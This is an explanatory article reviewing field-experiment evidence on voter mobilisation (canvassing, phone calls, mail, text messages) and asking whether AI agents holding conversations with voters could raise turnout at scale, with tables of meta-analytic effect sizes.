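# AI agents and voter turnout: can automated outreach get people to the polls?

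## What is voter mobilisation, and how is its effect measured?

Voter mobilisation means getting people to vote who might otherwise stay at home. It differs from persuasion, which means changing which candidate or side a person supports. Campaigners in the United States call organised mobilisation get-out-the-vote, or GOTV. It includes door-knocking, phone calls, letters and text messages, much of it in the last weeks before an election. AI agents, meaning software built on a language model that holds conversations or carries out outreach tasks with little human direction, could in principle either mobilise or persuade. Researchers have mostly studied whether such software can persuade, and finding out whether it can get people to the polls requires a different kind of evidence.

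### One vote or two

*Get Out the Vote* (Green and Gerber, 2019) describes how an organised campaign in 1998 used personal contact to bring hundreds of churchgoers to low-turnout Republican primaries for the Kansas State Board of Education. Conservatives took a six-to-four majority, and the next year the board voted to drop evolution from the state's science standards. Moderates won back control in 2000 and reinstated it, and control kept changing hands for years afterwards. Green and Gerber suspect that very few Kansans changed their minds about evolution, and that the board changed because different people turned up to vote.

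A campaign wants to increase its margin, its own votes minus the opponent's. Mobilising a supporter who would have stayed at home adds one to the margin. Converting someone who was going to vote for the opponent adds two, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other (Hill, Hopkins and Huber, 2021, *Not by turnout alone*). A candidate heading for defeat by 1,000 votes to 1,010 could win with eleven extra supporters, 1,011 to 1,010, or with six converts, 1,006 to 1,004. By this arithmetic, mobilisation is better value only if it costs less than half as much to bring out a supporter as to convert an opposing voter.

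Near a general election, mobilising a voter may well cost less than half as much as persuading one, because ordinary campaign contact persuades almost nobody. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and ran nine more. For contact in the last two months, their best guess from the pooled studies was one voter persuaded in 800. By then, they argue, people have learned what they care to know and follow their party. Contact did move votes in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label guides the choice. Conversations with AI seem much more persuasive, at least in surveys. In a 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved Americans' preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly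 Good at Political Persuasion*. On policy issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured shifts of roughly 9 to 12 points for the leading models of the time. But surveys make persuasion look more effective than it is in practice. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points and a campaign video raised it by 14, while Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that advertising has zero effect on the choice of candidate in a real general election. In a direct comparison, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one open conversation about universal basic income moved support by 21 points, while eight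 weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments when the subject came up moved it by 1.

Many voters switch sides from one election to the next. Hill and colleagues combined turnout records with precinct results in six states to study the shift between 2012 and 2016. They estimated that switching contributed more to the shift than changes in who voted in four of the states, and less in Nevada and Georgia. For 2024, Nate Silver calculated in Silver Bulletin's *Turnout didn’t cost Kamala Harris the election* that Democrats lost a net 6.4 million votes to switching and about 3.5 million to changes in who turned out. G. Elliott Morris, in Strength In Numbers (2026), found that switching also accounted for most of the Democratic gains of 2025. These findings are consistent with Kalla and Broockman's result, which covers only the direct effect of contact and advertising. Candidates, their positions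 and the news can shift an electorate over four years, but a campaign with three weeks left and a phone bank has fewer ways to change votes.

Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, warn that mobilising people who support the opponent is counterproductive. If 60 of every 100 extra voters back the candidate and 40 back the opponent, the candidate's margin grows by only 20 votes. Campaigns therefore estimate both how likely each person is to vote and whom they are likely to choose. A nonpartisan group that only wants higher turnout can ignore the second estimate. Silver Bulletin gives the example of a volunteer from Brooklyn who reminds someone in the Pittsburgh suburbs about the election, and that person then votes for Trump. Silver also doubts that turnout and persuasion separate cleanly, since many people stay at home because they like neither candidate, and another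 flyer won't change that. The distinction therefore describes the purpose of a contact better than it describes how the recipient decides.

### How a turnout experiment works

Suppose a campaign rings 50,000 people and 60% of them vote, in a district where turnout is 45%. The calls may have had no effect, because the campaign chose whom to ring and may have chosen regular voters. Green and Gerber complain that consultants often offer such comparisons as proof, or compare turnout with an earlier election or a neighbouring media market, without accounting for other differences.

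A field experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning each person on a list of registered voters to a treatment group, which the campaign tries to contact, or a control group, which it leaves alone. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, voting habits, interest in politics and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. After the election, researchers look up everyone in both groups in the official record of who voted and subtract the control group's turnout rate from the treatment group's. Apart from chance variation, the difference is the effect of the campaign's attempt to contact people.

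Because the effects are small, chance differences between the groups matter a good deal. With n people in each group and turnout near 50%, the standard error of the difference in turnout is about the square root of 0.5/n. For 10,000 people per group, that is 0.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±1.4 points, so an experiment of that size can easily miss a real effect of one point. With 100,000 per group, the margin shrinks to about ±0.4 points.

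The method works so well because researchers can check turnout against official records. In the United States, these records publicly show whether a person voted, though never for whom, and large studies such as *400 million voting records show profound racial and geographic disparities* use them. Persuasion researchers usually have to ask people whom they chose and hope for an honest answer.

Asking people whether they voted, or whether they plan to, is a poor way to measure turnout. Nickerson and Rogers note that people overestimate how much they will take part because they like to look like good citizens. *Who votes when*, a 2026 study of midterm and presidential electorates, reweights the US government's main turnout survey state by state to match outside turnout figures. Self-reports can be even more misleading in an experiment, because someone who has just had a friendly conversation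 about the importance of voting has more reason to promise to vote than someone in the control group whom nobody spoke to. The conversation would then seem to work even if it brought no extra people to the polls.

Records also contain errors because people move house and names fail to match. Hill and colleagues, for example, had to count a voter registered in a different precinct at each election as two separate people. But when people are assigned to groups at random, such errors should affect both groups about equally. They tend to make the measured effect smaller or less precise, and seldom produce an effect where there is none.

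### Effect per person targeted, effect per person reached

No campaign reaches everyone on its list, because some people don't answer the phone or the door. Its result can therefore be stated as the average effect on everyone on the list or the average effect on the people it reached. Readers who confuse the two can misjudge the effect by a factor of ten.

The effect per person targeted is the average rise in turnout among everyone the campaign tried to reach, including those it missed. Researchers call it the intent-to-treat effect, or ITT. The effect per person reached is the average rise among those whom the campaign got through to because it tried, which researchers call the complier average causal effect, or CACE. The contact rate, the share of targeted people whom the campaign actually reaches, connects them:

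effect per person targeted = effect per person reached × contact rate

In an invented example, a campaign targets 10,000 people and leaves another 10,000 alone as a control group. Its callers reach 2,500 of the people targeted, a contact rate of 25%. Turnout is 42% in the targeted group and 40% in the control group, so the effect per person targeted is 2 percentage points, or 200 extra votes. If the unanswered calls had no effect, all 200 votes must have come from the 2,500 people who picked up. The effect per person reached is then 2 divided by 0.25, or 8 points.

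Calculating the second figure by comparing the 2,500 who answered with everyone else could mislead, because people who answer may well be more likely to vote anyway. The division avoids this problem, but it assumes that a failed attempt has no effect and that nobody in the control group received the contact by accident. The first assumption can fail if someone hears a voicemail or sees a text preview on a locked phone.

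The division also depends on knowing the contact rate, which campaigns do not always record well. Kalla and Broockman had this problem with an older persuasion experiment in two Pennsylvania districts, where canvassing seemed to lower the candidate's support by 6 points per person targeted. The campaign had logged a contact rate of about 10% but thought that was too low, so the researchers assumed 20%, which made the loss 30 points per person reached. The logged rate would have doubled that to 60 points. Dividing by the contact rate also widens the margin of error in the same proportion, and at 20% it ran from a loss of 60 points to a gain of less than half a point.

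The effect per person reached measures how much a conversation changes someone's likelihood of voting, while the effect per person targeted measures how much the outreach raises turnout across the whole list. A conversation that raises turnout by 8 percentage points among the people it reaches, but reaches only 5% of the list, adds 0.4 points overall. A message that adds only half a point but reaches 80% of the list has the same overall effect.

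With software, "reached" can mean that a text message was delivered, opened or answered. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, only 60% of the people assigned to the stealthy chatbot had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, although the researchers had added features to encourage this. The average effect across everyone assigned was 0.034 standard deviations. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 0.057 per person who had such a conversation, still less than a sixth of the 0.36 they measured for the open conversation. The people who never saw the topic mentioned therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest is presumably because a passing remark has much less effect than a conversation devoted to the subject.

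### The election and the sender

How well a result applies to other elections depends on two circumstances. One is salience, or how much public attention an election gets. Salience is high in US presidential and midterm elections and very low in most local and judicial ones. Green and Gerber observe that even long-serving local officials are often unknown to most of their constituents, and the winning margin in a primary or municipal race is often under 500 votes. A reminder may inform someone who had no idea that a judge was up for election, but in a presidential race in a swing state it is one of many messages a voter receives. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 presidential campaign raised turnout by 7 to 8 points in the most heavily targeted states, but that estimate covers the whole campaign and doesn't show what one more phone call would add.

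The other circumstance is who makes the contact. Contact is cold when it comes from a stranger, and warm when it comes from a sender the person already knows or has signed up with, such as a friend, a union or a charity whose messages they chose to receive. In the latest edition of their book, Green and Gerber give special attention to "relational organizing", in which people urge their own friends to vote. An experiment on cold contact is weak evidence about warm contact, and vice versa, even when the message is the same.

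### Where AI agents come in

Green and Gerber conclude from hundreds of experiments by campaigns and academics that, in general, the more personal the contact, the more it raises the chance that someone votes. Door-to-door visits by volunteers work best, unhurried phone calls also seem to work, and recorded calls rarely get anyone to the polls. But personal contact is hard to do on a large scale. Nickerson and Rogers report that a volunteer reaches two to four people an hour on foot and 10 to 15 by phone.

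Older automated outreach could reach many people but could not hold a conversation. A recorded call plays the same message to everyone and cannot respond to questions. A mass text can reach a million phones, but someone has to handle the replies. An AI agent can answer them itself. It can explain what identification a voter needs or suggest early voting to someone whose night shift is the obstacle, and it can do so in Spanish or Vietnamese. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*, a voter-information project from 2026, points to the same abilities, namely sustained dialogue, answers that adapt to the user and support for dozens of languages. It also warns that language models state false things with confidence, which is a serious fault in a system that tells people when and where to vote.

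Some evidence suggests that the back-and-forth itself matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Without waiting for evidence on turnout, some campaigns already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, according to reports cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

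But those opinions came from people whom researchers had paid to take a survey. Voters at home can ignore the message, or enjoy the chat and still not vote. A canvasser's visit may work because of the information and the conversation, which software can supply to millions of people, or because another person took the trouble to come. Field experiments have found that turnout rises mainly through personal contact. It is not yet known whether AI agents that text, call or chat with voters can raise it in the same way at scale.

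## How much do personal and impersonal contact raise turnout?

Modern research on this question began in New Haven, Connecticut, shortly before the November 1998 election. Gerber and Green (2000), in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters to receive a visit, a phone call, letters or nothing. The messages were nonpartisan appeals to vote, in several wordings. Visits raised turnout substantially, mail raised it slightly and phone calls did not raise it. Mann and Haenschen, in *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analysis of Voter Mobilization Tactics by Electoral Salience*, put the effect of the visits at 8.4 percentage points per person reached, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 3.3 to 13.5. They list mail at 0.5 points and professional phone calls at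 −1.9, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Other scholars disputed parts of the analysis. J-PAL's *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, a summary by a research centre for randomised trials, lists a later correction and a replication of the disputed findings.

Canvassing also raised turnout elsewhere. Green, Gerber and David Nickerson sent canvassers out in six cities before local elections in 2001. They reached between 14% and 45% of the targeted households, depending on the city. J-PAL reports that turnout rose by 2.1 percentage points among people targeted and 7.1 points among those reached. The effect among those reached ranged from 0.2 points in Raleigh to 14.4 in Bridgeport and St Paul.

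The New Haven result for phone calls held up less well. Nickerson (2006), in *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout*, examined eight nonpartisan volunteer phone campaigns and found that they raised turnout by 3.8 percentage points. The New Haven calls came from a professional phone bank, so their failure may have had more to do with the callers than with the use of the phone.

Results like these led to the rule that personal contact works and impersonal contact barely does. Brookings' *Event Summary* (2004) reports that when Green and Gerber launched the first edition of *Get Out the Vote*, they described direct mail and phone calls as costly and ineffective, said e-mail and robotic calls failed too, and said door-to-door visits could be "surprisingly effective and affordable". The fifth edition came out in November 2023. A review in *Choice*, a magazine for academic librarians, summarises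 its evidence as showing that mass appeals are ineffective and that "a personal interaction with an acquaintance" is much more likely to get someone to vote. This claim is narrower than the one from 2004 because it concerns acquaintances, while most of the experiments behind the original rule used strangers.

### What 240 experiments add up to

Researchers prefer to run their trials in elections that draw little attention, because effects are larger there and a smaller sample can detect them. Campaigns then apply the findings to presidential races. Mann and Haenschen examined how much this matters in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*. They sorted the 240 US experiments in the 2019 edition of Green and Gerber's book by type of election. Even-year general elections with US House seats on the ballot counted as high-salience, and all others as low-salience.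 For each method, they calculated an average that gives more weight to more precise experiments and allows the true effect to vary from place to place.

They expected smaller effects in the big elections for two reasons. First, people who stay at home even in a presidential year tend to care less about politics and are harder to persuade to vote. Second, parties and civic groups also call and write to voters in the control group in such a year, so an experiment can only measure the effect of one additional contact.

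Effects below are in percentage points. The brackets hold the 95% confidence interval and the number of experiments.

| Method | Effect per person | Low-salience elections | High-salience elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | reached | 4.58 (2.97 to 6.18; 32) | 3.05 (1.20 to 4.90; 24) |
| Volunteer calls | reached | 3.62 (1.51 to 5.74; 12) | 2.28 (1.12 to 3.43; 20) |
| Paid calls | reached | 1.66 (0.89 to 2.43; 8) | 0.74 (0.31 to 1.17; 14) |
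| Social pressure mail | targeted | 2.45 (1.67 to 3.23; 15) | 1.38 (0.31 to 2.45; 5) |
| Other mail | targeted | 0.46 (0.26 to 0.66; 47) | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43; 38) |
| Cold texts | targeted | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.79; 6) | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.39; 4) |
| Warm texts | targeted | 2.90 (−10.25 to 16.05; 1) | 0.68 (−0.05 to 1.41; 8) |
| Recorded calls | targeted | 0.58 (0.08 to 1.09; 5) | 0.00 (−0.33 to 0.33; 2) |

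Every method was less effective in high-salience elections. Mann and Haenschen put the reduction at 33% to 76%, but the upper figure appears to come from warm texts, for which the low-salience estimate rests on a single, very imprecise experiment. For the six methods with at least four experiments in each type of election, the reduction ranges from 33% to 62%. In *Getting the Message Out*, Fortier-Chouinard, Bodet and colleagues (2022) separately reviewed the experiments on mail and also found that it works better in primaries.

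The main paper gives the lower end of the high-salience interval for warm texts as 0.05, which would make the effect statistically significant. The supplement gives −0.05, the figure that fits an interval centred on 0.68. Texts from a familiar organisation may well work better than texts from a stranger, but these eight experiments don't establish it.

Among people actually reached, a visit is estimated to raise turnout more than a volunteer's call, and a volunteer's call more than a paid caller's. This fits the old rule that more personal contact works better. But these estimates aren't directly comparable with those for mail and texts, because they leave out everyone who didn't answer, while the mail and text estimates include everyone on the list.

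### Counting the people who don't answer

Multiplying the effect per person reached by the contact rate makes visits and calls comparable with mail and texts. (Mann and Haenschen mistakenly describe this step as dividing in one sentence of their paper, but they multiply in their tables.) They put contact rates at about 25–30% for canvassers and 10–12% for volunteer phone banks. For professional call centres, they cite a fall from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. In a high-salience election, canvassing therefore adds 0.76 points at a 25% contact rate (3.05 × 0.25) and 0.92 points at 30%.

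| Method | Contact rate | Effect per person targeted, low salience | Effect per person targeted, high salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure mail | already included | 2.45 | 1.38 |
| Canvassing | 25–30% | 1.15–1.37 | 0.76–0.92 |
| Cold texts | already included | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Other mail | already included | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Volunteer calls | 10–12% | 0.36–0.43 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Paid calls | 6% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

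The order changes a good deal. An impersonal social pressure letter, which tells people that their voting record is public, ranks above volunteer canvassing. To match it, canvassers would have to reach more than 53% of their targets in low-salience elections and 45% in high-salience ones. Volunteer callers would need to reach at least 60% in either kind, and paid callers could not match it even if everyone answered. Ordinary mail and cold texts do about as well as volunteer calls or slightly better, although they would be nearly useless according to the rule. Canvassing still clearly outperforms all of these methods except social pressure letters, so Mann and Haenschen advise campaigns to canvass where people can be found at home and to text the rest.

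Social pressure mail's lead over canvassing is fairly solid in low-salience elections but doubtful in high-salience ones. The high-salience estimate for the mail comes from five experiments. Four found effects between 0.2 and 1.5 points, and the fifth, in Mississippi in 2014, found 3.4. The confidence interval for canvassing, converted at a contact rate of 30%, runs from 0.36 to 1.47 points, which is inside the interval for the mail. Mann and Haenschen also warn that social pressure can turn people against the sender, which turnout figures don't measure.

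The 6% rate for call centres is probably too low. Mann and Haenschen take it from a Pew Research Center report on response rates in telephone surveys, and agreeing to a survey is a bigger commitment than listening to a short reminder. In the supplement they assume 10% instead, which raises the estimated effect of paid calls to 0.17 points in low-salience elections and 0.07 in high-salience ones, though paid calls still rank last. At the 1997 rate of 36%, paid calls would have added 0.27 points in a high-salience election, about as much as ordinary mail.

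The multiplication also assumes that people who answer today respond as strongly as those who answered during the experiments. They may not, if willingness to open the door to strangers has declined faster among some kinds of voters than others. Even the effect per person targeted excludes some voters, because a text campaign can target only those whose mobile numbers it has.

These findings imply that AI phone calls can raise turnout only slightly. If an AI agent were as effective in each conversation as a volunteer, and one person in ten answered, its calls would raise turnout among everyone targeted by about 0.23 percentage points in a midterm or presidential election, practically the same as a cold text. Better conversations would increase turnout only among the tenth who answered.

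### Texts: message and timing

The largest experiment on texting, published by Katherine Haenschen and her colleagues in 2026, took place during the 2018 midterms. It covered about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states, more than all other published text experiments combined, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Texts from the nonprofit Vote.org raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people. Mann and Haenschen had calculated a very similar effect, 0.22 points, from four much smaller trials from the 2016 presidential election.

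VoteAmerica's evaluation memo on the same programme, *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs*, describes campaigns aimed at people of colour and unmarried women who had no prior link with the sender. The standard series of texts gave the election date, invited people to join millions of others in voting, and then gave the address of their polling place. In one trial, this series raised turnout by 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. A version that thanked people for being registered and reminded them that whether they vote is public record added 0.50 points, and one about the power of a single vote added 0.26. In another trial, asking recipients to get their friends and family to vote added 0.22 points, compared with 0.10 for the standard texts, while a prompt to add the election to their phone's calendar had no significant effect.

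The effect of the same standard message varied between trials by about as much as the effects of the best and worst messages differed within one trial. In Texas and Florida, the standard texts raised turnout by 0.50 points, as much as the social pressure version had elsewhere, and including the names of the candidates for governor made no clear difference. When the programme tried social pressure again in Mississippi's runoff that November, it did no better than the standard texts.

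In 13 states where many people vote early in person, the researchers also randomly varied whether the texts urged early voting, voting on Election Day, or both. Texts that urged only early voting led some people to vote sooner but did not raise turnout. A campaign that counted only early ballots would have mistakenly thought these texts were a success. Texts about Election Day raised turnout by 0.28 percentage points, and texts about both raised it by 0.32, which was not significantly more.

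Wrong phone numbers also lower the measured effect of texts. The average effect in the memos on in-person voting was 0.26 percentage points, but it rises to 0.42 when VoteAmerica excludes doubtful matches between voters and phone numbers, as well as texts that urged only early voting. Texts made no difference to people who were already very likely to vote.

One smaller trial is evidence against the idea that texting is a poor substitute for a visit. *Mobilizing Peripheral Partisan Voters* (Shaw, Dun and Heise, 2022) compared texts, visits, mail and calls among evangelical Christians with a middling record of voting in three competitive California districts in 2018. Texts raised turnout significantly, as did each of the other methods when followed by a text in late October. The trial covered a narrow group of voters, and the result on follow-ups suggests that texts may be useful mainly as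 a last reminder.

These trials all varied what the campaign sent but not what happened when a voter wrote back, which is where an AI agent would differ most from a mass text.

### Recorded calls

Recorded calls may not raise turnout even when they come from a popular politician. In March 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry recorded a call on behalf of Judge Don Willett, who was defending his seat in the Republican primary. Perry was popular with these voters, and the campaign aimed the call at his strong supporters. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* reports that the call reached 85% of the targeted voters, more often through an answering machine than by someone picking up, and did not significantly raise turnout.

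A small benefit from recorded calls remains quite possible, since Mann and Haenschen list the Texas effect as 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.0. *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* (Kling and Stratmann, 2022) found a benefit in a large partisan campaign during the 2014 midterm general election. The calls produced three extra votes per thousand people called. Three additional calls raised that to seven per thousand, but with six calls the effect was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because people had stopped listening or were annoyed.

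Mann and Haenschen may have put this experiment in the wrong group. Their supplement lists a 2014 trial by Kling and Stratmann, with the same effect of 0.3 points, as a primary and therefore as low-salience. If the two are the same trial, it belongs with the high-salience elections, where the average effect of recorded calls is zero and comes from only two experiments. The difference between low- and high-salience elections would then be smaller for recorded calls than the averages suggest.

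Haenschen and colleagues found that texts raised turnout by about three votes per thousand. Impersonal contact therefore has a small effect that only very large experiments can reliably detect, and many of the early trials that found "no effect" were too small to rule it out. Organisers may still prefer other methods. When We All Vote used recorded calls in 2024, but *Keeping the Parties Going* (2025), a review of its programme of parties at polling places, recommended dropping the calls, partly because they were hard to carry out and partly because of their measured impact.

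### The ranking in Europe

In Denmark the order of methods looks almost reversed. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, in *Moving the Campaign from the Front Door to the Front Pocket*, ran four text experiments with more than 300,000 voters across two elections. The effects ranged from 0.33 to 1.82 points per person targeted, with a pooled average of 0.74, three times the American figure for 2018. In one experiment, texts that arrived before Election Day worked better than texts that arrived on the day. (The American finding on early voting concerned the day on which the text told people to vote, so the two don't conflict.)

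Text message reminders raised turnout by different amounts in Finland and Sweden. In *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?*, Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues (2024) found a rise of about 0.9 percentage points among Finns aged 18 to 29 in a county election. In *Examining Voting Spillover Effects of Text Message Reminders*, Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson (2025) studied more than three million people in Sweden's 2019 European Parliament election and found a rise of 0.3 points. Half of that effect spilled over to household members who had received no text, so a simple comparison of individuals can undercount the votes a text produces. There was almost no spillover to workmates.

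When Mann and Haenschen added six experiments from other countries to their analysis of cold texts in low-salience elections, the average increase in turnout rose from 0.58 to 1.18 percentage points. Adding three to the high-salience group barely changed its average. One possible reason for the higher low-salience average is that American voters get more political texts than Danes or Finns do, but none of these experiments tested that.

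Canvassing has done worse in Europe than in the United States. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2016), in *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?*, pooled the experiments they could find in Western Europe and added two of their own. The average effect on turnout among people reached was 0.78 percentage points, with an interval from −0.16 to 1.71, compared with 2.50 in the American studies. In their Copenhagen experiment, volunteers reached 36% of the households on their list, and turnout was 0.8 points lower among the people targeted than in the control group. In their Randers experiment, where a trade union's youth branch visited its own members, turnout was 3.8 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance because the experiments were small.

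The pooled figure depends heavily on two large French studies in which canvassers did not follow the plan exactly. Correcting for this in a different way doubles the European average to 1.56, and the gap with America is no longer certain. There is little evidence that high turnout explains the gap, since the effect in the European experiments was much the same whether turnout in the control group was high or low. Bhatti and colleagues suggest instead that European voters are less used to political visitors, that European canvassers have less practice, and that a doorstep chat about a party list may be duller than one about a candidate.

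The average effect in those studies is roughly 0.35 percentage points per person targeted, assuming a contact rate of 45%, which is about the middle of their range. The Danish texts added more than twice as much. The comparison is rough because the elections and voters were different, but it gives European campaigns little reason to assume that a visit raises turnout more than a message.

### How old and how complete is the evidence?

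The newest of the 24 canvassing experiments in high-salience elections dates from 2010, so the American estimate of 3.05 points comes from a time before video doorbells were common or most people carried a smartphone. Some of the telephone experiments date from the 1990s. Mann and Haenschen warn that getting people to answer a door or a phone has become harder, and that texting was much less central to people's lives when many of the text trials took place.

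Multiplying by a recent contact rate corrects for only part of this. It accounts for the people who no longer answer, but the estimated effect on those who do still comes from the old experiments. Only new trials can show whether that effect has since shrunk, perhaps because people trust strangers less, or grown, perhaps because a real person at the door is now rare.

Nobody knows how many results are missing, either. Journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, which makes methods look better than they are. Campaigns and civic groups may hide a failure from donors or keep a success from competitors, so Mann and Haenschen don't say whether the missing results make the averages too high or too low. Green and Gerber collected many unpublished reports, which helps, but those came from organisations that were willing to share. When Mann and Haenschen searched for newer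 work, they found 13 further experiments on the methods in their tables and only one turnout experiment with a chatbot.

### Crowded elections

Campaigns spend most heavily on presidential elections, but the evidence for those elections is the thinnest. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential years. Sixteen of those tested ordinary mail and found an average effect of 0.05 points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 0.43 points in midterms. Eight tested canvassing and found an average effect of 3.72 points per person reached. That is more than in midterms, but the interval runs from 0.20 to 7.25, and Mann and Haenschen treat the difference as noise. Only one tested social pressure mail. Mann and Haenschen suspect that the estimates for all methods are too high for presidential years. Researchers have begun to add evidence from these years. Markovits and Green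 (2025), in *Predicting Canvassing Effectiveness*, asked colleagues to forecast the outcome of a 2024 trial that compared standard appeals with more "authentic" conversations.

The clearest recent evidence comes from Vote Forward, a group whose volunteers write letters to voters by hand. In 2024 they wrote 9.75 million letters in 53 campaigns across 28 states, and the group ran every campaign as a randomised experiment. Its main targets were 5.2 million "surge" voters, who had skipped the 2016 election but voted in at least one major election since. The letters had a negligible effect on them. Almost 76% of these people voted, so there were relatively few left to persuade. Volunteers sent nearly four million more letters to people who rarely vote or had only just registered, and these raised turnout in that group by 0.16 percentage points, or about 6,000 votes.

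Vote Forward describes 0.16 points as similar to the average for all measured presidential-year programmes. Its letters had done much better in 2020, and it attributes the decline to too many organisations contacting the same people. In a separate trial among Americans living abroad, whom campaigns mostly ignore, the letters added 0.4 points on top of two or three rounds of printed mail. This suggests the explanation is right but doesn't prove it, because overseas voters differ from others in more ways than the number of letters they get.

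Some programmes have had more than a tiny effect in presidential years. When We All Vote found that its polling-place parties raised turnout in 2024, although its estimate was imprecise. It also points to two earlier programmes with effects above one percentage point, a registration sweepstake in 2024 and festivals at early voting sites in 2016. All three offered people something other than another message. Some messages can still work when voters receive many others. The Environmental Voter Project's *Overview of Experiments Testing the Impact of Volunteer Postcards* reports that postcards combining a warning about what people stand to lose with some social pressure raised turnout among infrequent voters in several trials between 2022 and 2025, including in elections with quite different levels of turnout.

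If crowding is the main reason that effects shrink in big elections, cheap automated outreach could make the crowding worse. A campaign that runs the only AI agent in a county judge's race may get effects similar to those seen in other low-salience elections. In a presidential race, every campaign could run an agent, and each would add to the messages that voters already ignore.

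## Why does personal contact work, and can software do the same?

A canvasser at the door reminds people that there is an election and may get them to think about when they will vote. The visit also shows them that somebody made the effort to come, and perhaps that somebody will notice if they don't vote. An experiment that compares visits with no visits measures these effects together, so it can't show which parts software would have to reproduce. Researchers have learned more by testing the parts separately, mostly by letter, text and phone.

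### Reminders

People may intend to vote but forget. Dale and Strauss (2009), in *Don't Forget to Vote*, argue that people decide whether voting is worth the trouble when they register, and that afterwards a campaign only has to remind them in a way they will notice. On this view, direct mail and e-mail fail because people overlook them. The rival view is that contact works by making people feel connected to others. Text messages can help decide between the two because they are hard to miss but impersonal. In an experiment with 8,053 people around the 2006 general election, Dale and Strauss found texts raised turnout by 3.0 percentage points, about as much as a volunteer's phone call.

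But these people had given their numbers to someone who registered them in person, or had signed up on a website. Malhotra, Michelson and colleagues (2011), in *Text Messages as Mobilization Tools*, point out that the text may have worked by reminding them of that earlier contact, or of an implied promise to vote. To test this, they sent Dale and Strauss's most successful message to strangers in San Mateo County, California, the day before a low-profile local election in 2009, and ran a second trial in the 2010 primaries. The texts to strangers raised turnout by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Malhotra and colleagues call this comparable to the effect Dale and Strauss found, but it is less than a third as large. Some of the difference may come from the earlier contact, although the elections and the voters differed too.

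A reminder should matter most to people who are already close to voting. In the local election, the text raised turnout by about 16 points among habitual voters and hardly affected anyone else. In the primaries, it raised turnout among occasional voters. The overall effect in the local election was below one point, so habitual voters can have made up only about a twentieth of that sample, or several hundred people, which makes the 16-point estimate very uncertain. In Sweden, Lindgren and colleagues found the largest effect among people who were unlikely to vote.

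Software can send reminders without holding a conversation. Addressing people by name made no difference in San Mateo, and Dale and Strauss's texts worked less well when they included the number of a voter helpline. But reminders seem to explain only part of a visit's effect. The pooled effect of cold texts in low-salience elections is 0.58 points per person targeted. If only a third of recipients read them, that would be about 1.7 points per reader, still less than half the 4.58 points for a visit.

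### Making a plan

People who intend to vote may still not have worked out how to fit it into their day. In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) tested whether a phone call could help them do so. Their sample was 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania. A commercial phone bank called a minority of them in the last three days before the 2008 presidential primary, and the rest formed a control group.

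The standard script reminded people of the election and of their duty to vote. A second script also asked whether they intended to vote. The third added three more questions: when they planned to vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing just before. Psychologists call the answers "implementation intentions". In theory, linking an action to a particular moment, such as leaving work at five, makes people more likely to do it. The effects below are in percentage points.

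| Script | Per person targeted | Per person reached | Reached, one eligible voter at home | Reached, two or three at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Asks about intention | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Asks about the plan | 0.9 | 4.1 | 9.1 | −1.5 |

The planning call had a large effect on people who were the only eligible voter in their household and no detectable effect on the others. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters already discuss such details among themselves. People in one-voter households were more likely to answer "don't know" to each of the three questions. But Nickerson and Rogers had not predicted this difference and explained it only afterwards. Across the whole sample, the estimates are also too imprecise to show how much the planning questions added to the simple question about intention.

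An AI agent could ask the same questions and then use the answers to help, for instance by checking whether the polling place will still be open when someone's shift ends. But people would first have to reply. *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results*, by Gold, Rosmarin and colleagues, describes an attempt to get young voters in seven states to plan their vote by texting them. About 300,000 people were due to receive questions about their plan and an invitation to submit it online. Only 341 submitted one, and turnout was no higher than in the control group. Texts that gave people their polling place, or a link to find it, raised turnout by 0.2 percentage points. Those texts were also more personal and went out closer to Election Day, so the content may not explain the difference.

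Still, 5.8% of recipients, nearly 17,000 people, answered the planning text in some way. If an agent had turned every reply into a conversation as effective as the Pennsylvania calls, at 4.1 points each, it would have produced about 690 extra votes, or 0.2 points across the whole list. The polling-place texts raised turnout by as much without any conversation.

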